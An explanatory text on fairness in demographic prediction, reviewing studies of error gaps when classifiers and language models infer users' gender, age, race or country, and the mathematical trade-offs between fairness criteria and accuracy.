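A model trained on people's posts can have different error rates across groups even when it has plenty of text from each, because the same words can be informative for one group and not for another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai et al., 2024) uses matched samples of Black and White Americans, with depression as the target trait and race as the audit attribute. More severe depression was associated with more frequent use of words such as "I" and "me" among White people but not among Black people.

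Models that predicted depression from language worked fairly well for White people and poorly for Black people. Training a model only on Black people's posts didn't help, although the usual explanation for such a gap is that a group makes up too little of the training data. Either Black participants' posts contained less information about their depression, or the models used the wrong kind of information. A developer would need to find out which before deciding whether to collect more posts.

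Error gaps can also arise because the words that predict a trait reveal the author's group. In *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, Wang and Singh (2023) examined this with American Twitter users who had answered a survey and agreed to link their answers to their accounts. They predicted whether 541 of these users owned a gun and whether another 473 were willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine. They then compared the models' errors by gender, which was never an input to the models.

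The best of six models for predicting gun ownership was a logistic regression that used word counts and account statistics. It was right for 77% of one gender and 67% of the other. Wang and Singh call these the "privileged" and "unprivileged" groups but don't say which gender is which. Given their standard errors, the true gap could be from about 1 to 18 points.

The model's overall accuracy was 72%, barely better than the 70.4% it would get by predicting that nobody owns a gun. The best vaccination model was 70% accurate, although 84.6% of the sample was willing to get the vaccine. Unless the researchers tested it on a more balanced sample, which they don't mention, it made many more errors than if it had predicted that everyone was willing. Its accuracy was 75% for one gender and 63% for the other, but even a fair comparison between two groups has little value if the model isn't useful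 for either.

These models also appear to have amplified the difference between women and men. In the gun sample, 31.8% of men and 26.7% of women owned guns, a difference of 5 points, but the logistic regression's predicted rates differed by almost 13. In the vaccine sample, willingness differed by 5 points, but the best model's predictions differed by 22. Some of this increase could be noise, because the researchers averaged absolute differences over five small test sets.

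To look for proxies, Wang and Singh trained a second logistic regression to predict gender from the same features. They then counted how many of the 20 to 60 most predictive features the two models shared. More overlap means the model relies more on features that also distinguish women from men. Next, they changed the mix of training examples to weaken the link between gender and the outcome. The overlap fell by about half, and the gap in predicted gun ownership fell to 5 points, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. These results are consistent with gendered language causing much of the gap, but they don't prove it, because changing the training examples affects everything the model learns.

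The study also tested three existing models that predict gender from tweets. One used BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. It seemed to work better for women in the gun sample, where it correctly identified 79.9% of women and 74.7% of men, but better for men in the vaccine sample, where it correctly identified 73.7% of women and 78.4% of men.

| Gender model | Gun sample: women | Gun sample: men | Vaccine sample: women | Vaccine sample: men |
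|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese | 77.5% | 81.8% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| BERT | 79.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| BERT with emoji | 78.5% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% |

Chance is enough to explain the reversal for BERT, although it looks like the one between networks on Alibaba. Each sample had between 229 and 305 people of each gender, so the gap is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and none of the six gaps is larger than that. Five of them favour men, which is a reason to test the models on more people, but not enough to conclude that they work worse for women.

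### People and places with little data

Error rates only cover people with enough data for a model to make a prediction. Wang and Singh removed everyone with fewer than ten tweets because the models performed too poorly on them. When they raised the minimum from 10 to 50 tweets, the ratio of women to men stayed fairly stable, so the removal is unlikely to have greatly distorted the comparison by gender. But the reported accuracy doesn't apply to the many people who rarely post. Among American adults on Twitter, the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets.

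The participants were also unusual in agreeing to link their Twitter accounts. Only 689 of the 9,544 people in the vaccine survey did so, and 473 remained after the researchers removed those with missing answers or too few tweets. These people may write differently from other Twitter users, so the gaps in this sample may not hold when the model is applied to others.

Places can also have too little data. Nerini and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the age, income and home values of small neighbourhoods from reviews on Yelp, a site where people rate local businesses. Their paper is part of Ferrara's (2026) thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained a recommender on 2.7 million reviews by 96,825 people, and it learned a vector for each business. People tended to review businesses in neighbourhoods with similar incomes, so these vectors also contained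 information about the neighbourhoods.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from a business's vector whether the business was in an area above or below the median for income, home value or age. They gave each business the label of its ZIP code in training, then tested the classifier on census block groups, which are much smaller, by averaging the predictions for the businesses in each one. A useful model would classify a poor block group in a rich ZIP code as poor, even though its businesses were labelled rich in training.

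The best model on average improved the AUC by 2.5 points for age, 2.6 for income and 2.9 for home value over a baseline that gave every block group its ZIP code's value. The gains varied between cities. For income, the same model beat the baseline by 4.1 points in Nashville but fell 0.9 points below it in Saint Louis.

Nerini and colleagues observed that cities with more businesses tended to benefit more, although the pattern isn't consistent. The gain for age was 2.5 points in Philadelphia, which had about 15,000 businesses in the data, and 4.8 in Indianapolis, which had about 2,500. All five cities in the study are large, so the results can't show how quickly the method deteriorates in smaller ones. The researchers expect small settlements to have too few reviews for it to work.

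The method makes no prediction for a neighbourhood without reviewed businesses. People who write reviews may also differ from those who live nearby, so the prediction for a neighbourhood could reflect its visitors more than its residents, even if it has many reviews. The researchers acknowledge both problems, but the AUC can measure only the second because it excludes neighbourhoods without a prediction.

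Missing predictions can make a model look equally good for two groups when it isn't. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the people for whom it makes a prediction, in both cities and rural areas. If it makes predictions for 95% of city residents but only 50% of rural residents, it is right about 76% of all city residents and 40% of all rural residents. An auditor who compared only accuracy among people with predictions would miss this 36-point gap. Reporting the share of each group that gets a prediction, alongside the error rates, would reveal it.

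## Error gaps when language models infer who a user is

A shop needs some customers of known gender to train a classifier, but a language model can predict gender without those examples. Anyone who has Ana's chatbot messages can paste them into a prompt and ask whether the writer is a man or a woman. The model's prediction is based on associations between people, words and topics that it learned from its training text.

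### Asking and probing

Asking a language model for a trait is different from running a classifier on a stored embedding. No fixed vector represents Ana, nobody has fitted weights to labelled users, and the answer can change with the wording of the question. Probing is closer to the shop's method. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every word in a conversation. Researchers train a probe to predict the user's gender or age from the activations at the end of the conversation. These activations are like a temporary user embedding that changes with every message. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about someone during a conversation.

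*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used probes to show people what Llama-2-Chat-13B had inferred about them as they typed. Because no real conversations with labelled users were available, the researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models role-played people of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On held-out synthetic conversations, the probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age. With 19 real people, average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78% after six turns. Over all turns, it was 70.4% for the eight men and 58.6% for the 11 women, but a gap between such small groups could easily be chance.

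The probes' high scores on synthetic conversations are weak evidence of a user model, because a language model writing as a woman tends to include many clues to her gender. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier given only the words of these conversations predicted all four traits almost as well as the probes did. Llama may still have a user model, but testing for one requires conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

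Some experiments connect probes with what a model writes. Chen and colleagues shifted Llama's activations along a probe's direction, once towards "woman" and once towards "man", and had it answer 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. With the more effective of two kinds of probe, GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which gender for 93% of the questions, compared with 50% by guessing. Shifting the activations can therefore change the answers, although an ordinary conversation may not shift them enough to do so.

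A probe can also detect a trait that has no effect on the model's answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 71.7% accuracy, against about 50% by chance. Changing the name did not affect the model's answers, but changing gender-associated wording did.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, compared asking and probing on the same conversations. They trained the probes only on introductions in which simulated users either stated a trait or gave no information about it. The users then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified up to 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

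Yet when the researchers had the users ask directly about their own traits, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, when asked for a story about the user visiting a festival of their own culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. A model that doesn't name a user's race may still write as if it had inferred one. But the probes don't always work well on text unlike their training data. Even in neutral conversations, those for Gemma and Llama gradually came to classify users as children.

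### ChatGPT histories from four countries

Zaman and Garimella tested what a model can infer from real people's complete ChatGPT histories. In February 2026 they collected the histories from paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. The final sample had 1,057 people. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, in a 4-bit version that stores its weights less precisely to save memory.

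The model first checked every message for direct statements about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "I am 25", and the researchers removed the messages it flagged. The model then read each user's remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and named the user's age bracket, gender and country.

The paper's introduction describes also removing place names, but its methods section describes using them only to measure how much people disclose. Some of the country predictions may therefore rely on places that users mentioned.

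The table below compares the model's weighted F1 scores with two baselines. The conventional classifier learned from labelled users' words, writing style and topics.

| | Age | Gender | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the largest group | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Conventional classifier | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The language model did much better than the conventional classifier on gender and country, but only slightly better on age. Its results also varied much more across groups than the classifier's did.

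| Group | People | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 360 | 50% | 76% |
| **Men** | 697 | 89% | 79% |
| **Aged 18–24** | 389 | 69% | 60% |
| **Aged 25–34** | 424 | 51% | 53% |
| **Aged 35–44** | 185 | 35% | 36% |
| **Aged 45 or over** | 59 | 0% | 0% |
| **Brazil** | 205 | 81% | 98% |
| **India** | 456 | 95% | 88% |
| **Nigeria** | 206 | 75% | 99% |
| **Pakistan** | 190 | 53% | 98% |

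### How a good score hides these failures

Weighted F1 calculates an F1 score for each class and averages the scores in proportion to the size of the class:

$$F_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of people in class $c$, $N$ is the total number of people, and $P_c$ and $R_c$ are the precision and recall for that class. F1 is 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. Women make up 34% of the sample, so the weighted score is $0.34 \times 0.61 + 0.66 \times 0.84 = 0.76$. The 59 people aged 45 or over make up less than 6% of the sample, so missing all of them lowers the weighted age score by at most 0.06. Macro-F1, which counts every class equally, is lower than the weighted score for all three traits, at 0.38 for age, 0.72 for gender and 0.84 for country.

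A model can get a higher weighted score without being more accurate for a small group. Among the Indian participants who also shared their search and video histories, the weighted F1 for gender was 0.88, but recall for women was still only 53%. The score was higher largely because only 18% of these participants were women.

In the full sample, the model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. It labelled only 56 of the 697 men as women. Estimating the number of women from its labels would give 237 instead of 360. The 39-point gap in recall between men and women has a 95% interval of about 33 to 45 points, so chance can't explain it. Recall for women was 51% with half of each user's history and 50% with all of it, so a lack of data can't explain the gap either.

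The result for older people is also clear, even though the group was small. The model missed all 59 of them, which is compatible with a true recall of at most about 5%. It rarely chose the oldest bracket, since the published precision and recall figures imply that about 98% of its answers were one of the three younger brackets. It also missed all 18 older Indian participants when it read their Google searches, YouTube searches or viewing histories instead, so the failure isn't specific to ChatGPT logs.

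The model named the wrong country, or gave no usable answer, for 89 of the 190 Pakistani users and 51 of the 206 Nigerian users. At most 113 of these 140 people can have been misread as American or British, because the model named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in the whole sample. In places, the paper wrongly describes all 140 that way. The model's precision for India implies that it also labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

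### Where the errors come from

To find out why the model made these errors, Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations, 200 for each trait. They identified themes in the first 150 and then looked for them in the other 450. A second researcher checked 60 of the explanations and agreed on 91.7% of the themes. The model tended to treat technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. For example, it put people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets.

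These explanations are plausible but don't prove what caused the errors, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. A better test would be to change the topics in a woman's history from Linux to cooking, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predicted gender changes.

The prompts may also have influenced the results. The only sample answer in the gender prompt was "Male", and the only one in the age prompt was "18-24". But the age prompt for Google searches had no sample answer, and the model still missed everyone aged 45 or over.

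Zaman and Garimella compared four models on 100 people per trait, and accuracy for gender ranged from 62% to 76%, but they reported recall by group only for the best model. Its results are enough to show that removing self-descriptions doesn't prevent these inferences, since anyone can download the model and use it to make them, but the size of the gaps for language models in general remains unknown. All four models were 4-bit versions, so the effect of the lower precision is also unknown. Stronger models might infer more, or they might refuse to answer. The participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries, so the older ones may have been unusually hard to tell from younger users.

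### Evidence from other models

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Kimi K2.6, on 7,481 real conversations. It identified gender correctly in 58.6% of them, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the largest group. It also beat this baseline for English proficiency, but did worse than the baseline for age, education, marital status, ethnicity and religion. It predicted "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often.

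In predicting gender, Kimi made 18% fewer errors than always guessing the largest group would, and Llama-3.3-70B made 30% fewer, although Kimi had only one conversation per prediction and Llama had months of messages. Probes on two smaller models did much worse on real conversations than earlier probes did on synthetic ones. Even when the researchers simplified each trait to two equally common classes, the best macro-F1 scores were only around 0.70.

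Models can also guess a user's traits without any evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to infer five traits of the writer from 212 questions without demographic clues (for example, what to know before going on a cruise). GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models' guesses leaned towards men, White people, city residents and the highly educated.

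A model that usually guesses "man" by default will have high recall for men even when it has learned nothing about them, which could explain part of the recall gap in the ChatGPT histories. Llama-3.3-70B was among the models that guessed most often, and Panda and colleagues' follow-up analysis includes 105 questions where it guessed that the writer was a man and 64 where it guessed a woman.

However, the DAIQ prompt told the models to infer the traits, so the results partly measure how readily the models follow instructions. A prompt that encouraged the models to abstain nearly eliminated the guesses about gender and race, though some models still guessed that the writer was highly educated.

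Models that process speech can also infer who a user is from their voice, and their errors don't always favour the same gender. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested eight such models. On one dataset, Voxtral identified 93.4% of the female speakers but only 11.1% of the male ones, while AF-3 identified 78.0% of the female speakers and 99.9% of the male ones. Accuracy for elderly speakers ranged from 0% to 96.3%, so a model with access to voice won't necessarily miss older people.

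### How inferences change answers

A wrong inference matters more if it changes the help someone gets. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied this with film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained cues associated with a group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, where the other had neutral phrases. They compared the recommended films and the activations in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

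Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White people changed none. Where the effect was strong, a larger difference in activations usually went with a larger change in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. To test whether the activations caused the change, the researchers took the average direction $v$ in which a cue shifted them and altered the activations $h$ during the model's answer:

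$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h)\, v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$. In Qwen3-8B, altering the race direction with $\alpha = 5$ reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by up to 12.8 percentage points, while altering a random direction had almost no effect. Setting $\alpha = 5$ reverses the part along $v$ and makes it four times as large, so the result shows that the direction can influence recommendations, but not how much of the original change came from it.

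The method also often failed to isolate one trait. In 18 tests on conversations with cues for two traits, it significantly reduced content associated with the targeted trait in seven, and it left content associated with the other trait unchanged in only three of those seven. A model might recommend films about Black culture after a mention of Kwanzaa simply because the topics are related, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer a person's race to choose films.

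A model may still follow stereotypes after a user states a trait. In the 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some simulated users stated their gender and then discussed topics associated with another one. The probe for Llama identified the wrong gender for up to 38.6% of them. Shifting the activations towards the stated group largely corrected this error in all three models. For users who had not stated a trait, shifting the activations towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

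Real conversations produced much smaller differences between groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of real conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most distinct groups differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. These groups got different answers to at most two in 50 yes-or-no questions. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

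Conversation topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Users got higher salary recommendations after discussing luxury travel and lower ones after discussing job searches. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower on average. Topic can therefore act as a proxy for age and create a gap between age groups even if the model never infers anyone's age.

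### Different cues, different conclusions

Auditors often signal a user's group with a single cue, such as a name, and treat the result as the effect of race or gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of cue matters. They used names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels to signal that users were Black or White, and asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice.

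In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the racial group that got the more favourable advice changed depending on the cue used. The favoured gender also changed in eight of nine, although the gender comparisons didn't use dialect as a cue. An audit that used only one cue would have found the opposite of what most cues showed in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

The cues also differed in how often they led a model to infer the user's race. When asked for the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99.3% of the time if the prompt stated that the user was Black. It gave that answer 9.7% of the time for African American dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% for names, depending on the list they came from, and less than 2% for earlier conversations. An audit based on earlier conversations may therefore find little difference between Black and White users because the model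 rarely infers race from such conversations.

When GPT-5.2 inferred a user's race, its salary recommendations for the same question were $1,239 higher if it inferred that the user was Black rather than White. Once the researchers accounted for the inferred race, the race they had signalled made no significant difference to the recommended salary. The inferred race had no significant association with the model's medical or legal advice.

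*Remembered as Brief* (2026) added a line stating a user's trait to the stored memory of recent models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, and measured how often their answers left out important information. A note that the user spoke English as a second language raised this rate by 8 percentage points for Gemini, with an interval of 1 to 15 points, and a note about dyslexia raised it by 7. Every other increase, including those for low income and leaving school at 15, was 5 points or less. These small effects may not carry over to dialect, which changes the wording of the request itself.

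OLMo 2, the third model in Tonneau and colleagues' study, never identified users as Black from their dialect when the researchers asked. Yet switching to African American dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice, and reduced one type of favourable outcome by 8%. Auditors who only asked OLMo 2 to name the user's race would have missed this effect, so dialect needs its own test.

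## What equal error rates cost in accuracy

If a model correctly labels a smaller share of women than of men, a developer can often close the gap by moving the cut-off for the label "woman". The model then labels more women correctly but also mislabels more men as women. If men are the larger group, the total number of mistakes usually rises.

### One threshold for women and men

Suppose Ana's shop gives every customer a score, and 25% of its customers are women. Men's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and women's with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The shop labels everyone who scores above a threshold $t$ a woman.

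The most accurate threshold is the score at which a customer is equally likely to be a woman or a man:

$$0.75\,e^{-t^2/2} = 0.25\,e^{-(t-2)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives $2t - 2 = \ln 3$, so $t \approx 1.55$. At this threshold the model correctly labels $\Phi(1.55) = 94\%$ of men but only $\Phi(2 - 1.55) = 67\%$ of women. Its overall accuracy is $0.75 \times 0.939 + 0.25 \times 0.674 = 87.3\%$.

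Recall is equal for both genders when $\Phi(t) = \Phi(2-t)$, which happens at $t = 1$. Recall for each gender and overall accuracy are then both $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. Among 1,000 customers, the shop correctly classifies about 42 more women but misclassifies about 74 more men, so accuracy falls by 3.2 percentage points.

The loss in accuracy depends on how well the embedding separates the genders. In the following table, women stay at 25% and only the distance between the two means changes.

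| Distance between means | Recall at the most accurate threshold (men, women) | Accuracy at that threshold | Accuracy with equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95%, 27% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 94%, 67% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 97%, 87% | 94.5% | 93.3% |

With the weakest embedding, equal recall lowers accuracy by more than 8 points, to below the 75% that labelling everyone a man would achieve. The loss is also larger when the minority is smaller. If women were 5% of customers and the means were 2 apart, equal recall would lower accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%.

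When the shop moves the threshold from 1.55 to 1, ordinary accuracy falls, partly because it gives the 750 men three times as much weight as the 250 women. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, rises from 80.7% to 84.1%, so someone who cares equally about both genders could call the change an improvement.

Equalizing the error rates lowers precision for "woman" from 79% to 64%. The shop now counts 329 women among its 1,000 customers, when the true number is 250. The most accurate threshold gave 214.

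### Equal precision or equal error rates

When the target trait is not the audit attribute, a model can have the same recall and false positive rate in every group, but its precision will usually differ between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains this with an identity that follows from the confusion matrix.

Suppose a service predicts which of its users are minors. In a country with $N$ users, a share $p$ of them minors, the model finds $Np \times \text{recall}$ minors. Precision is the share of flagged users who really are minors, so the model also flags $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ adults for every minor it finds. Dividing the number of flagged adults by all $N(1-p)$ adults gives the false positive rate:

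$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

If recall and precision are the same in two countries but $p$ isn't, the false positive rates must differ. The table shows what happens when minors are 20% of users in one country and 5% in the other.

| What the service equalises | What still differs | 20% minors | 5% minors |
|---|---|---|---|
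| Recall at 90%, precision at 80% | False positive rate | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Recall at 90%, false positive rate at 5% | Precision | 82% | 49% |

If flagged users have to prove their age, equal precision means that adults in the first country have to do so nearly five times as often as adults in the second. Equal error rates remove this difference, but then about half of the flagged users in the second country are adults. The service could equalise both precision, at 80%, and the false positive rate, at 1.2%, but it would then find only 19% of the minors in the first country.

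The identity allows few exceptions other than equal base rates, such as a model with no false positives. Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and the tool had roughly equal precision for both groups at most cut-offs. If its recall had also been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found it was nearly twice as high, partly because recall was also higher for Black defendants.

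The identity doesn't determine which rate should be equal across groups. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still harm one group more than another, depending on how people use it.

Predicting probabilities instead of labels doesn't avoid the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a model can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The requirements are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the trait, and the same for people who don't.

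A short calculation shows why. Let $y$ be the average score of minors and $x$ the average score of adults, each the same in both countries. Calibration makes the average score in a country equal to its share of minors:

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

The right-hand side is the same in both countries, so $p$ must be too, unless prediction is perfect ($x = 0$ and $y = 1$). If the scores are calibrated and minors' scores instead average 0.80 in both countries, adults' scores average 0.05 in the first country and about 0.01 in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

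### The price of statistical parity

These results limit which fairness criteria a model can meet at once. Statistical parity also directly limits accuracy. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that if a model gives two groups the positive label at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

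Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates and $q$ the share of each group that gets the positive label. In either group, $q$ equals the base rate plus the false positives minus the false negatives, all as shares of the group. The distance between $q$ and the base rate therefore can't exceed the false positives plus the false negatives, which is the group's error rate. Adding the two groups gives

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|$$

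For the two countries with 20% and 5% minors, the error rates must add up to at least 15%, so at least one of them is 7.5% or more.

When a model predicts gender and the groups are women and men, the base rates are 1 and 0, so under statistical parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least 1. For example, a model that labels 30% of each group as women misses 70% of women and mislabels 30% of men. A gender model that satisfies statistical parity between women and men is therefore no better than random labeling.

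Approximate parity allows lower error rates than exact parity, because the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the size of the remaining gap. In gender prediction, the gap and the two error rates always add up to exactly 1. The shop's earlier model labelled 79% of women and 12% of men as women, a gap of 67 points, and its error rates of 21% and 12% add up to the other 33. Each point by which the shop narrows this gap adds a point to the sum of the error rates.

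For other traits, the bound is a minimum, and the actual errors can be far higher. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict whether American adults earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. They then trained a second network to guess gender from the first one's internal vectors, and penalised the first network when the second guessed correctly.

| Strength of penalty | Gap in positive predictions | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates |
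|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0% |

Closing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but closing the last 0.4 points lowered it by another 3.5. At a gap of 3.2 points, the lower bound on the sum of the error rates was only 16.5%, but the sum was already 27.5% before any penalty. Parity also barely narrowed the difference between men's and women's error rates, which went from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

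Removing a trait from finished embeddings involves a similar conflict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on methods that stop linear classifiers from predicting a trait across the whole population. If the trait is associated with the task, these methods must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the trait linearly detectable among people with the same task label.

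### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to reach equal opportunity or equalised odds without retraining the model. The developer keeps the scores but uses a different threshold for each group.

Suppose half of the shop's younger customers and half of its older customers are parents, and the shop predicts which ones. The average scores of parents and non-parents are 2 standard deviations apart among younger customers, but only 1 apart among older customers, about whom the shop has less data. To satisfy equal opportunity, the shop sets a threshold for each age group that finds 84% of the parents in that group. This wrongly labels 16% of younger non-parents and 50% of older non-parents as parents.

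Equalised odds also requires the false positive rates to match, and no threshold for older customers gives both 84% recall and a 16% false positive rate. The best the shop can do for them is about 69% recall with a 31% false positive rate. It must therefore make its predictions for younger customers equally inaccurate, for example by reversing a random 22% of those predictions. This lowers accuracy for younger customers from 84% to 69% and leaves accuracy for older customers unchanged. Hardt and colleagues' procedure gets the same rates by choosing randomly between two thresholds.

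"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" measured how much profit a lender would lose under each fairness rule, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. It assumed that lending is profitable when a borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared each rule with using the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
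|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds reduced the lender's profit much more than equal opportunity did because, as in the parenthood example, the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group with the least informative scores. These figures measure profit under one assumed cost of default, so they can't be read as a loss of accuracy.

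The bigger problem for demographic prediction is that the shop must know a customer's group to choose the threshold. Zhao and Gordon point out that many applications lack this information at prediction time. For equal recall between women and men, the shop would need to know Ana's gender before choosing the threshold for predicting it. With only one threshold, closing the gap means trading men's errors against women's, as in the first example.

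If the shop predicts gender but compares age groups, the method isn't circular, but the shop may not know anyone's age either. It could predict age first and use that to choose the threshold, but errors in age would bring back part of the gap. Suppose recall is 90% for younger women and 70% for older women at a common threshold, and separate thresholds would make it 80% for both. If the shop puts 20% of each group in the wrong age group, recall becomes about 83% and 75%, a gap of 8 points instead of the original 20. This assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread and that age errors are unrelated to the scores. A model that recognises no one over 45, like the one Zaman and Garimella tested on ChatGPT histories, would give every older user the threshold meant for younger ones.

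### Making the better-served group worse off

Reversing younger customers' labels at random makes the parenthood predictions equally accurate for both age groups without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that it happens because researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups, and a method can close that gap by harming one group instead of helping the other.

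Their objection applies to harm that isn't needed to help the worse-off group. In the parenthood example, the shop could restore accuracy for the younger customers without affecting any older ones. With the single gender threshold, however, the shop finds 42 more women only because it accepts 74 more mistakes about men. People can disagree about whether that exchange is worthwhile, but the women do gain from it.

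Hardt and colleagues defend strict equality. They argue that if a company can't profit from its better predictions for one group, it has a reason to collect better data about the others. This argument depends on the lower accuracy hurting the company. If the shop barely notices that it has become worse at recognising younger parents, it has little reason to invest in better data, and its younger customers suffer instead. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications of this kind and conclude that they rarely apply in practice.

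The objection to giving up accuracy for equal error rates is clearest where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. Demographic predictions are less straightforward, because a customer who doesn't want a shop to know about their children may be glad when it guesses wrong. But an adult who loses access to a service because a model classifies them as a minor has a much stronger complaint.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. In the gender example, the shop could require at least 75% recall for both women and men. Setting the threshold at 1.33 would give 75% recall for women, 91% for men and 86.8% accuracy. This lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 for full equality. The shop would still have to justify choosing 75%, and women would still have lower recall than men.

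### Whether better data removes the conflict

All these calculations treat the model's scores as fixed, but many gaps come from poor data, and better data can reduce them while making the model more accurate. In the gender example, if a new embedding moves the means from 2 to 3 standard deviations apart, accuracy rises from 87.3% to 94.5% and the gap in recall falls from 27 points to 10, even though the shop still uses the most accurate threshold.

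The largest study of this effect is about American property taxes. Assessors often have little information about a house, so their estimates are too close to the local average, and owners of cheap houses pay too much while owners of expensive ones pay too little. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used data on 26 million sales to compare models given three facts about each property with models given up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those 908.

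They also tested whether neighbourhood data from the census would improve on the assessments counties use. Of 1,619 counties, 238 had significant changes in both measures. Both measures improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine one improved while the other worsened.

These results are good evidence that weak models can be improved on both measures, but they don't contradict the mathematical limits. Smith and colleagues added information, whereas the theorems concern the effect of imposing equality on a model. Their measure of fairness also compares assessments with true sale prices, so a perfect model would satisfy it, but a perfect model of gender or age can still violate statistical parity.

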